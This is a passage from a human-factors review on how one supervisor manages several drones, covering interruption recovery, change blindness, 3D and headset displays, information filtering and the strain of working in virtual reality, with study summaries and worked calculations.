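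Cues can also mislead. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people solving simple puzzles and found that cues noted before the break sped up their return, but that changing those cues during the break slowed it. A drone's camera picture changes all the time, so "the grey patch at top left" is a poor reminder, while "the gully below the ridge" will probably still work. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found that people took longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions. An operator who leaves drone 2 to deal with drone 4 will therefore find it harder to resume after a complicated rescue than after a simple recall.

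To explain why recovery is gradual, Altmann and Trafton proposed that people recall a task piece by piece, and that each piece helps bring back the next. They modelled the time for each move as

*time = F × e^(−A)*

where *F* is the time for the first move and *A* is the help from everything recalled so far. If *A* is 0 for the first move, 0.5 for the second and 0.75 for the third, approaching 1, and if *F* is 4 seconds, the moves take 4.0, 2.4 and 1.9 seconds and level off near 1.5. These values are close to the ones that fitted the students' data. If the model is right, a display that reminded the supervisor of one useful detail, such as the last command she gave drone 2, could speed up more than one step.

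### Changes that people miss

When the supervisor returns to a display, she also has to find out what changed while she was away. People are bad at this, a problem called change blindness. A sudden movement normally catches the eye, but someone who was looking elsewhere can find the change only by comparing the display with her memory of it, and memory keeps few of the details.

*Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events* (DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues, 2004) studied this with a naval combat display containing eight objects of interest. On nearly a third of the trials, people needed two or more attempts to pick out the object that had changed. On 15 per cent of the trials they made three wrong choices, after which they did no better than chance. Guessing would have found the right object first time on only one trial in eight, so people clearly noticed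 many of the changes. But they still often failed, even though the display held only two more objects than the supervisor's six drones.

In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) had 35 people watch about 50 simulated aircraft around a ship and report significant changes, such as an aircraft losing height or crossing into a closer range ring. The screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes at a time while the aircraft flew on. In *Getting Back Up to Speed*, St. John and Smallman (2006) report that people without any aid missed as many as 48 per cent of the changes that happened during these breaks. They also missed 30 per cent of the changes that happened while they were watching, so they would still miss many even if a display removed every interruption.

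St. John and Smallman also point out that when a scene moves, a person returning to it has to work out which object in the new scene corresponds to which object in the old one, and may have to guess when the objects look alike. Numbered labels solve this for six drones, but they don't show the supervisor that drone 6 was moving a minute ago, or that it was climbing.

People also overestimate how well they will do. In *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, Smallman and St. John (2005) describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people without aids correctly identified only 34 per cent of the critical changes. Participants' confidence that they could do the task was 26 per cent lower after they had tried it. Supervisors asked whether they need help noticing changes may therefore give the wrong answer.

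### Keeping a list of what changed

Smallman developed a software tool called CHEX (Change History Explicit) that detects significant changes for the user and adds each one to a table beside the map. Clicking a row highlights the aircraft involved. St. John and colleagues compared this table with several other aids, including an instant replay that showed the missed period at 20 times normal speed. The times below are measured from the change to a correct report, excluding time when the screen was blank.

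| Aid | Changes while watching | Changes during an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 s | 23 s |
| Instant replay | 22 s | 32 s |
| Change-history table | 1 s | 10 s |

People with the table missed no changes, while people with no aid or with the basic replay reported only about 60 per cent of them. The replay took time and still left people to spot the changes themselves, yet they used it about 30 times in every 15-minute session. Another group, who saw red triangles on the aircraft that had changed, missed few changes but made the most errors, because the triangles showed which aircraft had changed but not how.

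The experiment overstates how useful the table would be in practice. The software logged the same changes people had to report, so much of their job was copying entries from the table into the report. Real detection software would miss some changes and raise false alarms. Each group also had only seven people, and one of the experimenters had designed the tool.

An independent test gave a much less favourable result. Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015), in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, gave 62 students a fuller task, in which they classified aircraft as hostile or harmless, rated how urgent each threat was, and fired missiles at the hostile ones. In half of the four-minute sessions, questions interrupted them for 24 seconds. One group had a change-history table modelled on CHEX, another had a timeline showing when each aircraft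 could reach the ship, and a third had neither.

Students without an aid first acted 2.1 seconds after the interruption, compared with 2.6 seconds for those with the table and 3.0 seconds for those with the timeline. Students with the table rated their mental load higher than those without an aid. Students with the timeline let hostile aircraft get closer to the ship before destroying them, and there was a weaker sign that students with the table did too. Practice over the session didn't remove the disadvantage.

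Eye tracking provided a possible reason. In the 40 seconds after an interruption, students spent only 5 to 7 per cent of their time looking at the aids. But students with an aid looked mostly at the centre of the radar, while those without one scanned its edges and looked back and forth between parts of the screen. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that high workload had narrowed the attention of the students with aids. If so, adding a panel can change how people look at the rest of the screen, even if they rarely look at the panel.

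The two experiments differ in ways that probably explain much of the conflict. Hodgetts and colleagues showed at most ten aircraft at a time, and none became hostile during the interruption or within 20 seconds of it, so the table listed nothing urgent when the students returned. St. John and colleagues showed 50 aircraft, with up to six significant changes during a long interruption. The hillside falls between the two, with few drones but potentially serious changes while the supervisor is busy. A list that appeared only when something important had happened would suit her better than a permanent one. St. John and Smallman reached a similar view after an experiment with simulated missions, in which showing new messages directly on the map worked better than making people click to see them. They thought the extra clutter might be worthwhile just after an interruption but not during ordinary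 monitoring.

Researchers have tried other kinds of recovery aid. The University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* describes an interactive timeline of past events that a team's supervisor can consult on a separate display to the side. An aid could also track the supervisor's attention. In *Single operator, multiple robots*, Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton (2010) proposed a model of an operator's awareness based on eye movements. A system built on such a model might alert an operator that she hasn't looked at drone 6 for a minute, though it couldn't determine whether she had understood what she last saw there.

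Software could go further and tell the supervisor which drone to look at next. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) recommend using such a model only as guidance and leaving room for the operator's judgement, because in unpredictable settings small changes can make its predictions badly wrong.

### What a window hides

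When drone 2's picture fills the screen, the other five drones are hidden. The supervisor has to remember to check them, decide which one to open, and work out how the new picture relates to the last one. This gets harder as a system grows, because a window of fixed size shows a smaller share of it.

In a 1984 paper, David Woods proposed designing displays with more "visual momentum" to make switching between views easier. He took the idea from film, where an audience follows a cut easily if the earlier shots have prepared them for it. Visual momentum is high when a person can use what she understood from one view to interpret the next, instead of starting again each time. A designer can raise it with an overview that stays visible, landmarks that appear in more than one view, or views that overlap at the edges.

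On the hillside, the overview could be a small map of all six drones in the corner of the screen. If the ridge is marked on both the map and the camera pictures, the supervisor can tell at once which way drone 4 is facing when she opens its panel. To provide overlap, drone 4's panel could also show the edge of the strip drone 2 is searching. These measures help her find a drone and get her bearings, but they do little to remind her why she had opened drone 2's panel.

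Under Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell's proximity compatibility principle (1995), information that a person has to combine should be close together, and information that needs undivided attention should stand apart. "Close" can mean near in space, but a shared colour, a connecting line or a single shape can also tie information together. The shrinking ring around drone 4 follows this principle because it combines the three figures she needs for a recall. If a technician asks over the radio for the exact battery level, a plain number away from the clutter of the map is better than the ring.

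The principle helps to explain a result from the first CHEX experiment. Smallman and St. John compared a table linked to the map with a plain table, and with a plain table plus red circles around the changed aircraft. With the plain table, people had to match each entry to a symbol on the map themselves. Adding the circles didn't improve performance, because they all looked the same and cluttered the map. When the map was crowded, people identified changes 40 per cent faster with the linked table than with the circles. A link that appears on request can connect two pieces of information without permanently taking up space around them.

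Moving information onto the map doesn't always bring a clear gain. In *Enhancing RoboFlag Users' Situational Awareness*, Shankar, Jin and colleagues twice redesigned the screen for a game in which one person directs a team of robots to capture a flag. The first redesign put the command buttons in order and hid rarely used settings. The second also moved the robots' status from a panel at the bottom into the robot symbols, which changed color as fuel ran low and changed shape to show whether a robot was attacking or defending. Average awareness scores for the 24 participants rose from 0.7 with the original screen to 6.8 with the first redesign and 7.5 with the second.

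The difference between the two new versions was not statistically significant, so most of the measured gain came with the tidying up. Even that gain is uncertain, because the scores were self-ratings on SART, Shankar and colleagues didn't record how well people played, and everyone used the original screen first, while they were still learning the game. The study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from coloured symbols.

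Another way to avoid the window problem is to add screen space. With enough monitors, all six panels can stay open and the supervisor can switch between them by moving only her eyes, without the scrolling that raised interaction effort on Olsen and Wood's smaller display. But a person looking at one display can't see a change on another. This makes change blindness a concern for the naval operators whose work DiVita and colleagues had in mind, who already use large displays spread around them. St. John and Smallman warn that looking at a side display too often or for too long, or placing it too far away, can disrupt the main task. They recommend keeping it close to the main display and limiting it to brief summaries.

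### What a glance could replace

An immersive display could give every drone a fixed place around the supervisor, so she could look or turn her head instead of opening a window. Virtual monitors in a headset apply the same idea to desk work. The table compares this fixed layout with a single monitor that shows only one panel at a time.

| Step in the switch | One monitor | Immersive display |
|---|---|---|
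| Find drone 4's panel | Search and click | Look, if she remembers where it is |
| Understand drone 4's situation | Read and combine the figures | The same |
| Recall drone 4 | Click | The same, or slower with hand controllers |
| Go back to drone 2 | Search and click again | Look back |
| Remember the grey patch | Recall it, or work it out from the picture | The same, perhaps with some help from the panel's position |
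| Discover that drone 6 has stopped | Compare the display with memory | The same, unless she sees it stop |

The first step matters more when the search takes longer. Suppose the supervisor takes 15 seconds per intervention, including 3 to find the right panel. With a neglect time of 90 seconds and no waiting, removing those 3 seconds raises her fan-out from 7 to 90 / 12 + 1 = 8.5. But if a row of monitors has already cut the search to one second, her fan-out is already 90 / 13 + 1 = 7.9, and a headset can add only about 0.6. An experiment that compares a headset with a single crowded monitor will therefore overestimate the headset's benefit for a control room that has a wall of screens.

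The slower part of switching is rebuilding the situation in memory, and a glance at the screen does little to help. Someone who moves between coding agents faces the same difficulty, since seeing an agent's window doesn't remind her what she had asked it to do or why. Keeping each window in a fixed position might provide a cue, just as people remember a passage by where it was on the page, but results for cues are mixed, so there is little basis for predicting that this would help.

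Being able to check a display at a glance could even encourage people to remember less. In *Improving the effectiveness of an interruption lag by inducing a memory-based strategy*, Morgan, Patrick and Tiley tested whether people prepare better for an interruption when information takes more effort to reach, on the theory that the effort makes them memorise more of it. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who can check drone 2 at any moment has less reason to memorise what it was doing. This is harmless while the information stays on display, but it becomes a problem when she needs to remember something the display never showed, such as her suspicion that the grey patch was smoke.

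Surrounding a supervisor with panels in a headset also puts some of them out of sight. If drone 6's panel is behind her, she can't see the drone stop, even out of the corner of her eye, whereas she might notice if all six panels were in front of her. Whether surrounding her with panels helps therefore depends partly on how many she needs to see at once. A fair test would show the same panels on monitors and in the headset, and would separately time how long she takes to look at the right drone and how long she then takes to give the right command. If the headset shortened only the first time, she would still need better cues and a record of recent changes to shorten the second, and an ordinary screen can show both.

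## What depth and layers add to a display, and what they obscure

On a flat map of the hillside, the fire service supervisor reads each drone's altitude from a label and works out the shape of the ridge from contour lines. A perspective view shows height, distance and the shape of the ground in one picture. Smallman, St. John and Cowen (2002), in *Human factors of 3-D perspective displays for command and control*, identify the viewpoint as the main difference. A conventional 2D display looks straight down, while a 3D display looks from above and to one side, usually at 25 to 45 degrees to the ground. Much of the research compares these two views on ordinary monitors, so its results apply only partly to headsets.

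Layers can help when battery warnings, flight paths and a weather map all need the same part of the display. A designer can keep them apart by making some transparent, placing them at different depths, or showing only some at a time.

### What one picture leaves uncertain

Each point in a picture could show an object at any distance along a line of sight. A map shows the scene from straight above, so that line is vertical and only altitude is unknown. In a 3D view from an oblique angle, the line is slanted, so a drone moving along it changes both its altitude and its position over the ground while staying at the same point in the picture. This is why Smallman and colleagues describe all three dimensions as somewhat uncertain in a 3D view.

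Suppose a monitor shows the hillside from a virtual viewpoint in the air, looking level towards the slope. To place a drone on the screen, the software divides its distance to the right of the line of view, or below it, by its distance ahead. It then multiplies by a constant that depends on the zoom. With a constant of 1,000 pixels,

*pixels from the centre = 1,000 × distance right or down / distance ahead*

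| Drone | Ahead | To the right | Below | Position on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 m | 40 m | 20 m | 100 right, 50 down |
| 3 | 400 m | 20 m | 20 m | 50 right, 50 down |
| 5 | 800 m | 82 m | 40 m | 103 right, 50 down |

Drones 2 and 5 appear 3 pixels apart in the picture, as if about to collide, but they are about 400 metres apart. Drones 2 and 3 appear 50 pixels apart but are only 20 metres apart. A supervisor who trusted the picture would worry about the wrong pair. A map would show both gaps correctly, but it would hide the vertical gap between two drones if one hovered directly above the other.

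Drone 5 should look half the size of drone 2, but the difference helps little when both are small symbols. Cowen, Smallman and Schiller (2000), in *Track Location Enhancements for Perspective View Displays*, tested added depth cues by having people look at aircraft on a display and then rebuild their positions with pins on a paper map. Smallman and colleagues report that varying symbol size is a poor way to help people locate aircraft. A vertical line from each drone to the ground would remove the ambiguity, because the foot of the line marks a spot on the hillside, but this would add six lines to the picture.

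Perspective also compresses depth more than width. If the viewpoint is 100 metres above level ground, a firebreak 100 metres wide spans 250 pixels when it is 400 metres away and 125 pixels at 800 metres. A stretch of ground 100 metres deep spans 50 pixels if it begins 400 metres away, but 14 if it begins at 800 metres. According to Smallman and St. John's *Naive Realism* (2005), the brain assumes that depths shrink at the same rate as widths. A supervisor who made this assumption would expect the far stretch to span 25 pixels. Because it spans only 14, she would judge it to be about 56 metres deep instead of 100.

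Smallman and St. John report the same error in 71 per cent of line drawings made by a large sample of psychology students. They argue that people rarely notice it because it is negligible within arm's reach, where handling things keeps their sense of distance accurate. Smallman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people adjusted the lengths of ten posts in a 3D scene to match a reference post, from four viewing angles ranging from straight down to 22.5 degrees. People matched the lengths correctly in both horizontal directions only when they viewed the scene from straight above.

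### Seeing a shape and judging a position

In 2001, St. John, Cowen, Smallman and Oonk proposed that 3D views are better for understanding shapes and 2D views for judging relative positions. Their first tests, described in *Using Two-Dimensional and Perspective Views of Terrain* (St. John, Oonk and Cowen, 2000), used shapes built from cubes. People saw either one perspective picture of a shape or a set of flat views from different sides, and had to pick the matching shape from three physical ones on a table. They were faster and more accurate with the perspective picture.

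The advantage reversed when the picture also contained a ball hovering above the block. People pointed out the cube directly beneath the ball far faster with the flat views. They then counted the moves north or south, east or west, and up or down from that cube to the ball, and were both faster and more accurate with the flat views.

St. John and colleagues then ran three tasks using 7-by-9-mile pieces of real terrain. They compared an oblique view from 45 degrees, a shaded view from directly overhead, and a map with contour lines coloured by altitude.

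| Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct view from the ground out of four | 18, each using all three views | Both shaded views faster than the contour map |
| Decide whether point B is visible from point A | 27, each using one view | Oblique view faster than the contour map, no significant difference in accuracy |
| Decide which of two points is higher | 27, each using one view | Contour map more accurate than either shaded view, no significant difference in speed |

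The results fit the proposal but were less dramatic than those with the blocks, as St. John and colleagues acknowledge. An oblique viewpoint may not always be necessary, since the overhead view did as well as the oblique one in the first task. Shading therefore probably accounted for much of the benefit. In the height task, the contour map had the advantage that people only had to compare two colours, but an altitude label beside each point would give the same information in a 3D view. A shaded overhead map with coloured contours might therefore give the supervisor most of the benefit of both kinds of display.

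Judging whether the ridge between drone 4 and its base will cut the radio link is similar to the second task, in which people were right 81 per cent of the time on average. A supervisor who has to know needs a more reliable answer than that, and software can calculate it from the terrain.

These experiments also complicate the proximity compatibility principle, which, as *Combining 2D and 3D Views for Orientation and Relative* explains, implies that people should do better with 3D displays when a task requires them to combine all three dimensions. Counting the moves from the cube to the ball required all three, yet people did better with separate flat views. Combining information in one picture helps only if the picture preserves the information the person needs, and a perspective view makes exact distances hard to judge.

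Most real work mixes the two kinds of judgement. In one task described by Smallman and colleagues, people had to place a chain of antennas across hilly terrain without exposing them to an enemy's line of sight. They did better with a 2D map, probably because they spent most of their time on fine adjustments. In a follow-up experiment, people only had to choose the most promising of three routes, and they were much faster with the 3D view. Smallman and colleagues therefore recommend using a 3D view to get one's bearings and then switching to a 2D view to act. The supervisor could use a perspective view to choose a gully for drone 4's flight home, then use a 2D map to check the drone's distance from the others.

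Such a switch has the same drawbacks as any other switch between views. In the antenna task, people did best with the two views side by side, but only by a small margin, and Smallman and colleagues suspected that moving between the views took considerable reorientation. *Visualization Task Performance with 2D, 3D, and Combination Displays* reports that people could use 3D displays for approximate positioning if the scene had cues such as shadows. For most precise tasks, they did better with a combination of flat and 3D views than with either alone. The experiments also suggest that the arrangement matters. One successful combination put the flat views around the 3D view in the same scene, which makes it easier to see how they correspond than when the views are in separate windows.

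### Why people ask for realism

People often prefer 3D views even for tasks they do better without them. Smallman and St. John call this naive realism, meaning too much faith in people's ability to get information out of realistic displays. They trace it to the beliefs that ordinary sight is easy, accurate and complete. If all three were true, a designer would only have to reproduce the scene for viewers to get the information they need from it.

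Sight feels easy because people are unaware of the guesses it involves. For example, the brain assumes that light comes from above, so the same patch of shading can look like a bump or, turned upside down, like a hollow. St. John and colleagues had to position the virtual sun in their terrain display carefully, because the wrong choice could make a ridge look like a canyon. People also miss much of a scene they believe they have taken in, as the previous experiments on change blindness show.

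The clearest examples come from naval displays. In tests of naming, memory and visual search, people did better with the abstract military symbols on conventional displays than with realistic 3D miniatures of aircraft and ships, although users liked the miniatures and expected them to be more useful. Many aircraft look alike, so accurate miniatures of them do too. Realistic miniatures can also confuse a change of height with a change of direction. Smallman and St. John show two aircraft that appear to be flying the same way, although one is flying level to the south-east and the other is descending to the east.

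Smallman and colleagues found that the realistic miniatures were better than the symbols for showing which way a craft was heading and whether it was an aircraft or a ship. They combined the two by putting the inside of a military symbol within a simplified outline of the craft. In a search experiment, this hybrid did at least as well as either original for all four kinds of information they tested. For six identical drones, the equivalent might be a plain arrow with a large number in it.

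Most of this evidence comes from one research programme for the US Navy, run by the people who proposed the theory. *Naïve Realism* (2011), a follow-up article, refers to many evaluations in which added realism impaired performance, so the gap between preference and performance seems to be real. The explanation is less certain, because people may also like a 3D display for being new or looking expensive. Whatever the explanation, supervisors' stated preference for a headset is poor evidence that they work better with it.

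### What two eyes and a moving head add

On an ordinary monitor, both eyes see the same picture. A headset gives each eye its own picture, and redraws both as the wearer moves. Two lines of sight from different places meet at only one point, so in principle stereo vision removes the ambiguity that made drones 2 and 5 look close together. How well this works depends on distance. For two objects in nearly the same direction, the difference between what the two eyes see is approximately

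*angle = eye separation × (1 / nearer distance − 1 / farther distance)*

in radians. Take a sandtable on a scale of 1 to 1,000, with one drone a metre from the supervisor's eyes and another 30 centimetres behind it. With her eyes 6.3 centimetres apart, the angle is 0.063 × (1 / 1 − 1 / 1.3) = 0.0145 radians, or about 0.8 degrees, which is wider than the full moon. If she leans 20 centimetres to one side, the drones shift against each other by about 2.6 degrees. Either cue would tell her at once that one drone is well behind the other.

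Seeing that a gap exists is easier than judging its size. On this sandtable, a depth error of one centimetre equals ten metres on the hillside. Smallman and colleagues point out that a display with every natural depth cue would only match ordinary vision, with which people also underestimate distances. If Smallman and St. John are right that people judge distances accurately within arm's reach, a sandtable placed there has the best chance of avoiding this problem.

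*What is 3D good for?* (McIntire, Havig and Geiselman, 2012) reviewed tests of stereo displays by type of task and found benefits for some tasks and none for others. Stereo can help people judge distances, find and identify objects, move or track them, and navigate. It can also help them understand, learn and remember the layout of a scene. The benefit may be small or absent if the task is simple or doesn't require depth, if the picture has other strong depth cues, or if the objects lie outside the range in which the display shows depth well.

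A fuller review followed in 2014, McIntire, Havig and Geiselman's *Stereoscopic 3D displays and human performance*, which summarises more than 160 publications, according to Berman's article *What is 3D Good For?* *A component task analysis of stereoscopic displays* (1994) had already warned that the benefit of stereo depends on the task, which makes it hard to predict for tasks nobody has tested. Lin and Woldegiorgis's *Interaction and visual performance in stereoscopic displays* (2015) still found problems with stereo viewing that researchers could not precisely explain.

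Only some of a supervisor's tasks involve depth. Stereoscopic depth could help her place a waypoint between two treetops or notice that two drones are converging, but it doesn't help her read a battery level or an AI agent's log.

In *Visuospatial task performance as a function of two- and three-dimensional display presentation*, Van Orden and Broyles (2000) had qualified air traffic controllers judge altitudes and speeds, direct aircraft and avoid collisions. The controllers used flat displays, perspective views, stereo displays and a volumetric display, in which lasers draw the image in a real volume of space. They judged altitude and speed at least as well with the flat displays as with any of the others. The volumetric display was best only for avoiding collisions.

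Avoiding collisions means predicting where several aircraft will be in a confined space. Van Orden and Broyles thought the volumetric display helped with this because it offered good stereo cues and let the scene shift naturally as the viewer moved. A headset that tracks the wearer's head provides both cues, so it might help a supervisor keep converging drones apart. The controllers' results give no reason to expect better readings of altitude or speed.

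### Inside the scene or outside it

If the supervisor instead stands inside a life-size copy of the hillside, the two drones are 1,000 and 1,300 metres away, and the stereo angle is a thousand times smaller, at about 0.0008 degrees. In a headset that shows 20 pixels per degree, one pixel covers 0.05 degrees, or 60 times as much. Leaning 20 centimetres to one side doesn't produce a visible shift either. For distant drones, a life-size view in a headset is therefore about as ambiguous as a perspective view on a monitor. The depth cues that make headsets attractive work mainly at close range, which favours a sandtable.

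An inside view is better for finding out what someone can see from a particular spot. In the first terrain experiment, people had to imagine standing in the middle of the map and looking towards one corner. St. John and colleagues describe this task as very difficult with all three displays. If the supervisor needs to know whether drone 4's camera can see into a gully, showing her the view from drone 4 is better than making her work it out from above.

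Giving directions is also difficult from inside the scene. The supervisor may see the gully to the left of the ridge, while a crew on the opposite slope would see it on the right. "North of the ridge" means the same to everyone, and a map or sandtable that keeps north in a fixed place lets her use such directions without turning the scene around in her head. This benefit disappears if she walks round the sandtable and loses track of which side she is on.

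A headset can let the wearer change viewpoint by growing or shrinking in the virtual scene. At normal size she stands on the slope, and at a thousand times that size she looks down on the terrain as if it were a model. Each change takes time, though, and she can't look into a gully and watch the whole fleet at once unless the display keeps a small map in view.

### When layers help and when they get in the way

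A semi-transparent overlay saves space but weakens whatever lies beneath it. Suppose a weather layer covers the map and live camera picture at 40 per cent opacity. The software mixes 40 per cent of the layer's colour with 60 per cent of the picture. If a patch of smoke was 20 units brighter than the hillside behind it, the difference falls to 12 units. With several even layers of the same opacity,

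*remaining contrast = original contrast × (1 − opacity)^number of layers*

so three of them would leave only 20 × 0.6³ = 4.3 units. The smoke may then be invisible even though nothing solid covers it. Thin outlines and lines do much less damage than filled areas, because they leave most of the picture untouched.

On stacked screens, depth can show which marks belong together, as colour does. It should help most when the layers contain similar marks, such as white flight paths over white contour lines. It can't help with solid text, which covers the same area of the map whether it is on the front screen or on the map itself.

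The gap between the panels also makes marks drift when the supervisor moves her head. If the panels are 12 millimetres apart and she sits 60 centimetres away, moving her head 10 centimetres sideways shifts the front layer by 2 millimetres against the map. On a map where one centimetre stands for 100 metres, the ring that shows drone 4's remaining range would slide 20 metres off the drone. A front panel is therefore better for messages that don't have to line up with anything, while rings and flight paths belong on the map. A headset avoids this problem because it can draw the ring at the drone's own depth.

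Labels in a 3D scene overlap when one drone passes behind another. Butters, Jonasson and Pawar (2021), in *Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision*, review several remedies. One lets each label slide up and down a pole attached to its object. Another merges nearby or similar labels when space runs short, but Butters and colleagues doubt that merging suits robots, because states such as "charging" and "inspecting" can't be meaningfully averaged.

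The remaining option is to hide some of the information. Semantic filtering hides it by type, so the supervisor might see flight paths but not battery levels. Spatial filtering hides whatever is far from the viewer, on the assumption that nearby things matter more. That is often true for someone walking around a site but can be dangerous for someone supervising a fleet. If the supervisor's viewpoint is at the base, spatial filtering hides the battery levels of the drones with the longest flight home. Either filter can also recreate the problem of the closed window, because the supervisor has to remember to look for what she can't see.

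### Testing filters with nine robots

Butters and colleagues, of University College London and the UK Atomic Energy Authority, tested both kinds of filter in virtual reality. They wanted to see whether filtering could help one person supervise the robots that will maintain future fusion reactors, where an operator for every robot would cost too much. The 26 participants were aged 21 to 54. Half worked with robots professionally, and some of these were experts in operating the remote-controlled arms at a fusion laboratory.

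Each participant directed nine simulated ground robots of three kinds. Explorers uncovered hidden parts of the site, support robots recharged others, and inspectors examined objects. The participant had to find three inspectors with flat batteries, charge them, inspect two objects, and send any robot that had entered a contaminated area back for cleaning. Each attempt had a four-minute limit.

The display had four layers. The first had text labels with each robot's number, task and exact battery level. The second used icons to show each robot's type and approximate battery level. The third showed planned routes as lines, and the fourth marked contaminated areas in transparent red. Participants could make themselves larger or smaller by moving their hands apart or together, and in some versions this also changed what they saw.

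| Version | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| No filter | All four layers, all the time |
| Slider | Layers chosen with a slider on the left hand |
| Size, by type | Details of single robots when small, information about the whole site when large |
| Size, by distance | Only nearby information when small, distant information as well when large |
| Size, by type and distance | Both size filters together |

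Everyone tried all five versions in random order. After each one, they filled in the NASA-TLX and rated how easily they could control, find and understand the information. The performance score went up with each robot charged and object inspected, went down with each contaminated robot, and included a bonus for finishing early.

The filters did not significantly change performance or any of the NASA-TLX ratings. The only difference in the other ratings was that participants rated finding information as easier without a filter than with the one that filtered by both type and distance. The average ratings were 2.3 and 3.4, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very hard). This is weak evidence, because the overall test across the five versions did not reach statistical significance.

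Participants' preferences were clearer. When they ranked the five versions from 1 (best) to 5, the version without a filter averaged 2.2, significantly better than the slider at 3.3 and the combined filter at 3.4. The two versions that filtered by distance ranked significantly worse as a group than the other three. But those three included the favourite, which had no filter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering by distance.

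The written comments help explain the rankings. In all nine comments about effort, participants preferred doing less to reach information. To read a robot's label with the combined filter, a participant had to shrink and then move close to the robot. One participant complained that the distance filter made it impossible to survey the robots quickly. In ten of the eleven comments on quantity, participants preferred to see as much as possible at once.

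Butters and colleagues think the filters failed to help because the full display was never overwhelming, and 16 of the 26 participants could finish the whole task in time. A filter can only hinder someone who can already handle the full display. Designers can therefore learn little from the experiment about displays that do overwhelm people, which are the ones that need filters. The experiment also doesn't show whether virtual reality made the work easier than monitors would have, because all five versions used a headset.

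The analysis could also have missed a modest change in load. Butters and colleagues treated each participant's five sets of ratings as if they came from five different people, instead of comparing each person's ratings with one another. Some people rate everything high, and this method counts such differences between people as noise. The averages and spreads they report also imply that the significant differences in ratings and rankings were only about half as large as the published effect sizes suggest.

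One participant disliked losing sight of distant icons but thought the distance limit might have suited the text labels. Butters and colleagues took this to suggest that icons and text may need different filters. On the hillside, the display could show a small battery icon for all six drones at any distance, and detailed figures only for the drone the supervisor was looking at. She would see far less text and still have drone 4's battery icon in view.

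## What wearing a headset costs the operator

A headset adds a load of its own. The fire service supervisor may find drone 4 with less effort on a virtual sandtable, but the headset weighs on her face, slightly blurs text and keeps her from clearly seeing the colleague beside her. A single NASA-TLX score combines the load of the task with the load of the device. An experiment has to give people the same work and information on a monitor and in a headset to separate the two.

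### A week of office work in virtual reality

In *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (Biener, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2022), sixteen university employees and researchers did their everyday work for five eight-hour days in a Quest 2 headset and five at a desk. Half of them started with the headset. It showed a single curved screen that matched the desk's 24-inch monitor in apparent size and resolution, and people used the same kind of keyboard and touchpad in both weeks. Because the headset offered no extra screen space to make up for its drawbacks, the comparison mostly measures the effects of the headset itself.

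| Average over the week | Desk | Headset |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX (0 to 100) | 34 | 46 |
| Usability (0 to 100, higher is better) | 74 | 55 |
| Frustration (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Self-rated productivity (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Eye fatigue | 1.09 | 1.61 |
| Simulator sickness | 9 | 34 |
| Typing speed (words per minute) | 47 | 43 |
| Length of a break (minutes) | 7.4 | 10.3 |

Task load was about 35 per cent higher with the headset and eye fatigue was 48 per cent higher. Both differences were statistically significant. Heart rate did not differ significantly, but recording faults left heart-rate data from only ten people.

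Two other people dropped out on their first day in the headset. One, who had regular migraines, stopped after four hours because the weight of the headset triggered one. The other could not sit in a relaxed position and felt anxious, nauseated and disoriented after about two hours. The averages exclude both people, so they understate the strain on workers in a workplace that gives everyone a headset.

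People adapted to some extent. Five said they got used to the headset, and many ratings improved within a day or two, but ratings at the desk improved too. Only eye fatigue fell significantly faster in the headset, by 0.07 points a day compared with 0.01 at the desk. At those rates, less than half of the average gap would close between the first day and the fifth. This result is weak because it is one of four such comparisons and only just reached significance on a one-sided test. Sickness scores were higher in the headset on all five days.

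With the Quest 2, an immersive display would have to reduce the supervisor's workload elsewhere by about 12 NASA-TLX points to offset the load the headset adds. That figure is a rough guide, because it comes from office work, which differs from watching drones, and the Quest 2 dates from 2020. Whether newer headsets lower it depends on what causes the load.

### Eyes and inner ear in conflict

If the supervisor takes drone 4's viewpoint in a headset, she sees the hillside tilt and slide past whenever the drone banks, but her inner ear senses no movement. This conflict is the usual explanation for motion sickness in headsets. A lag between her head turning and the picture updating causes a milder form of it. A sandtable that stays still in front of her avoids most of this conflict.

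The standard measure is the Simulator Sickness Questionnaire, in which people rate 16 symptoms from 0 to 3. The points go into three overlapping groups, nausea (*N*), eye strain (*O*) and disorientation (*D*), and

*total score = 3.74 × (N + O + D)*

Someone with a slight headache, slightly sore eyes and slight fatigue gets three points in the eye strain group and a total score of 11. Such mild symptoms explain how a day at a desk can produce a score of 9.

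*MR-Compare* (2026) reports symptom scores of about 18 after people spent 25 to 30 minutes inspecting a room in mixed reality with little walking. It also cites a meta-analysis with an average score of 28 across all studies and 27 for sessions of 20 minutes or more. Biener and colleagues' participants averaged 34 even though their virtual screen stood still, so visual motion was probably not the main source of their symptoms.

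Some people feel too sick to keep using a headset. *Effectiveness and adverse effects of immersive technologies used for rehabilitation of patients* cites a review of 46 experiments in which an average of 15.6 per cent of participants dropped out because of sickness. At a similar rate, a control room would need ordinary monitors for about one operator in six, though a sandtable with little motion should cause fewer dropouts than a simulated flight.

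### Focusing at one distance and converging at another

When a person looks at a real object, both eyes turn inwards to point at it and their lenses focus at the same distance. Most headsets fix the focus at one distance, while the two pictures make the eyes converge wherever the virtual object appears to be. In dioptres, the unit opticians use for lenses, the mismatch is the difference between

*1 / virtual distance* and *1 / focal distance*

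with both distances in metres. Suppose the headset's focal distance is 1.5 metres. A panel that appears two metres away has a mismatch of 0.17 dioptres, but a sandtable half a metre away has a mismatch of 1.33. Moving the sandtable back to one metre cuts this to 0.33, but also makes differences in depth harder to see. The close range at which stereo vision helps most is therefore also the hardest on the eyes.

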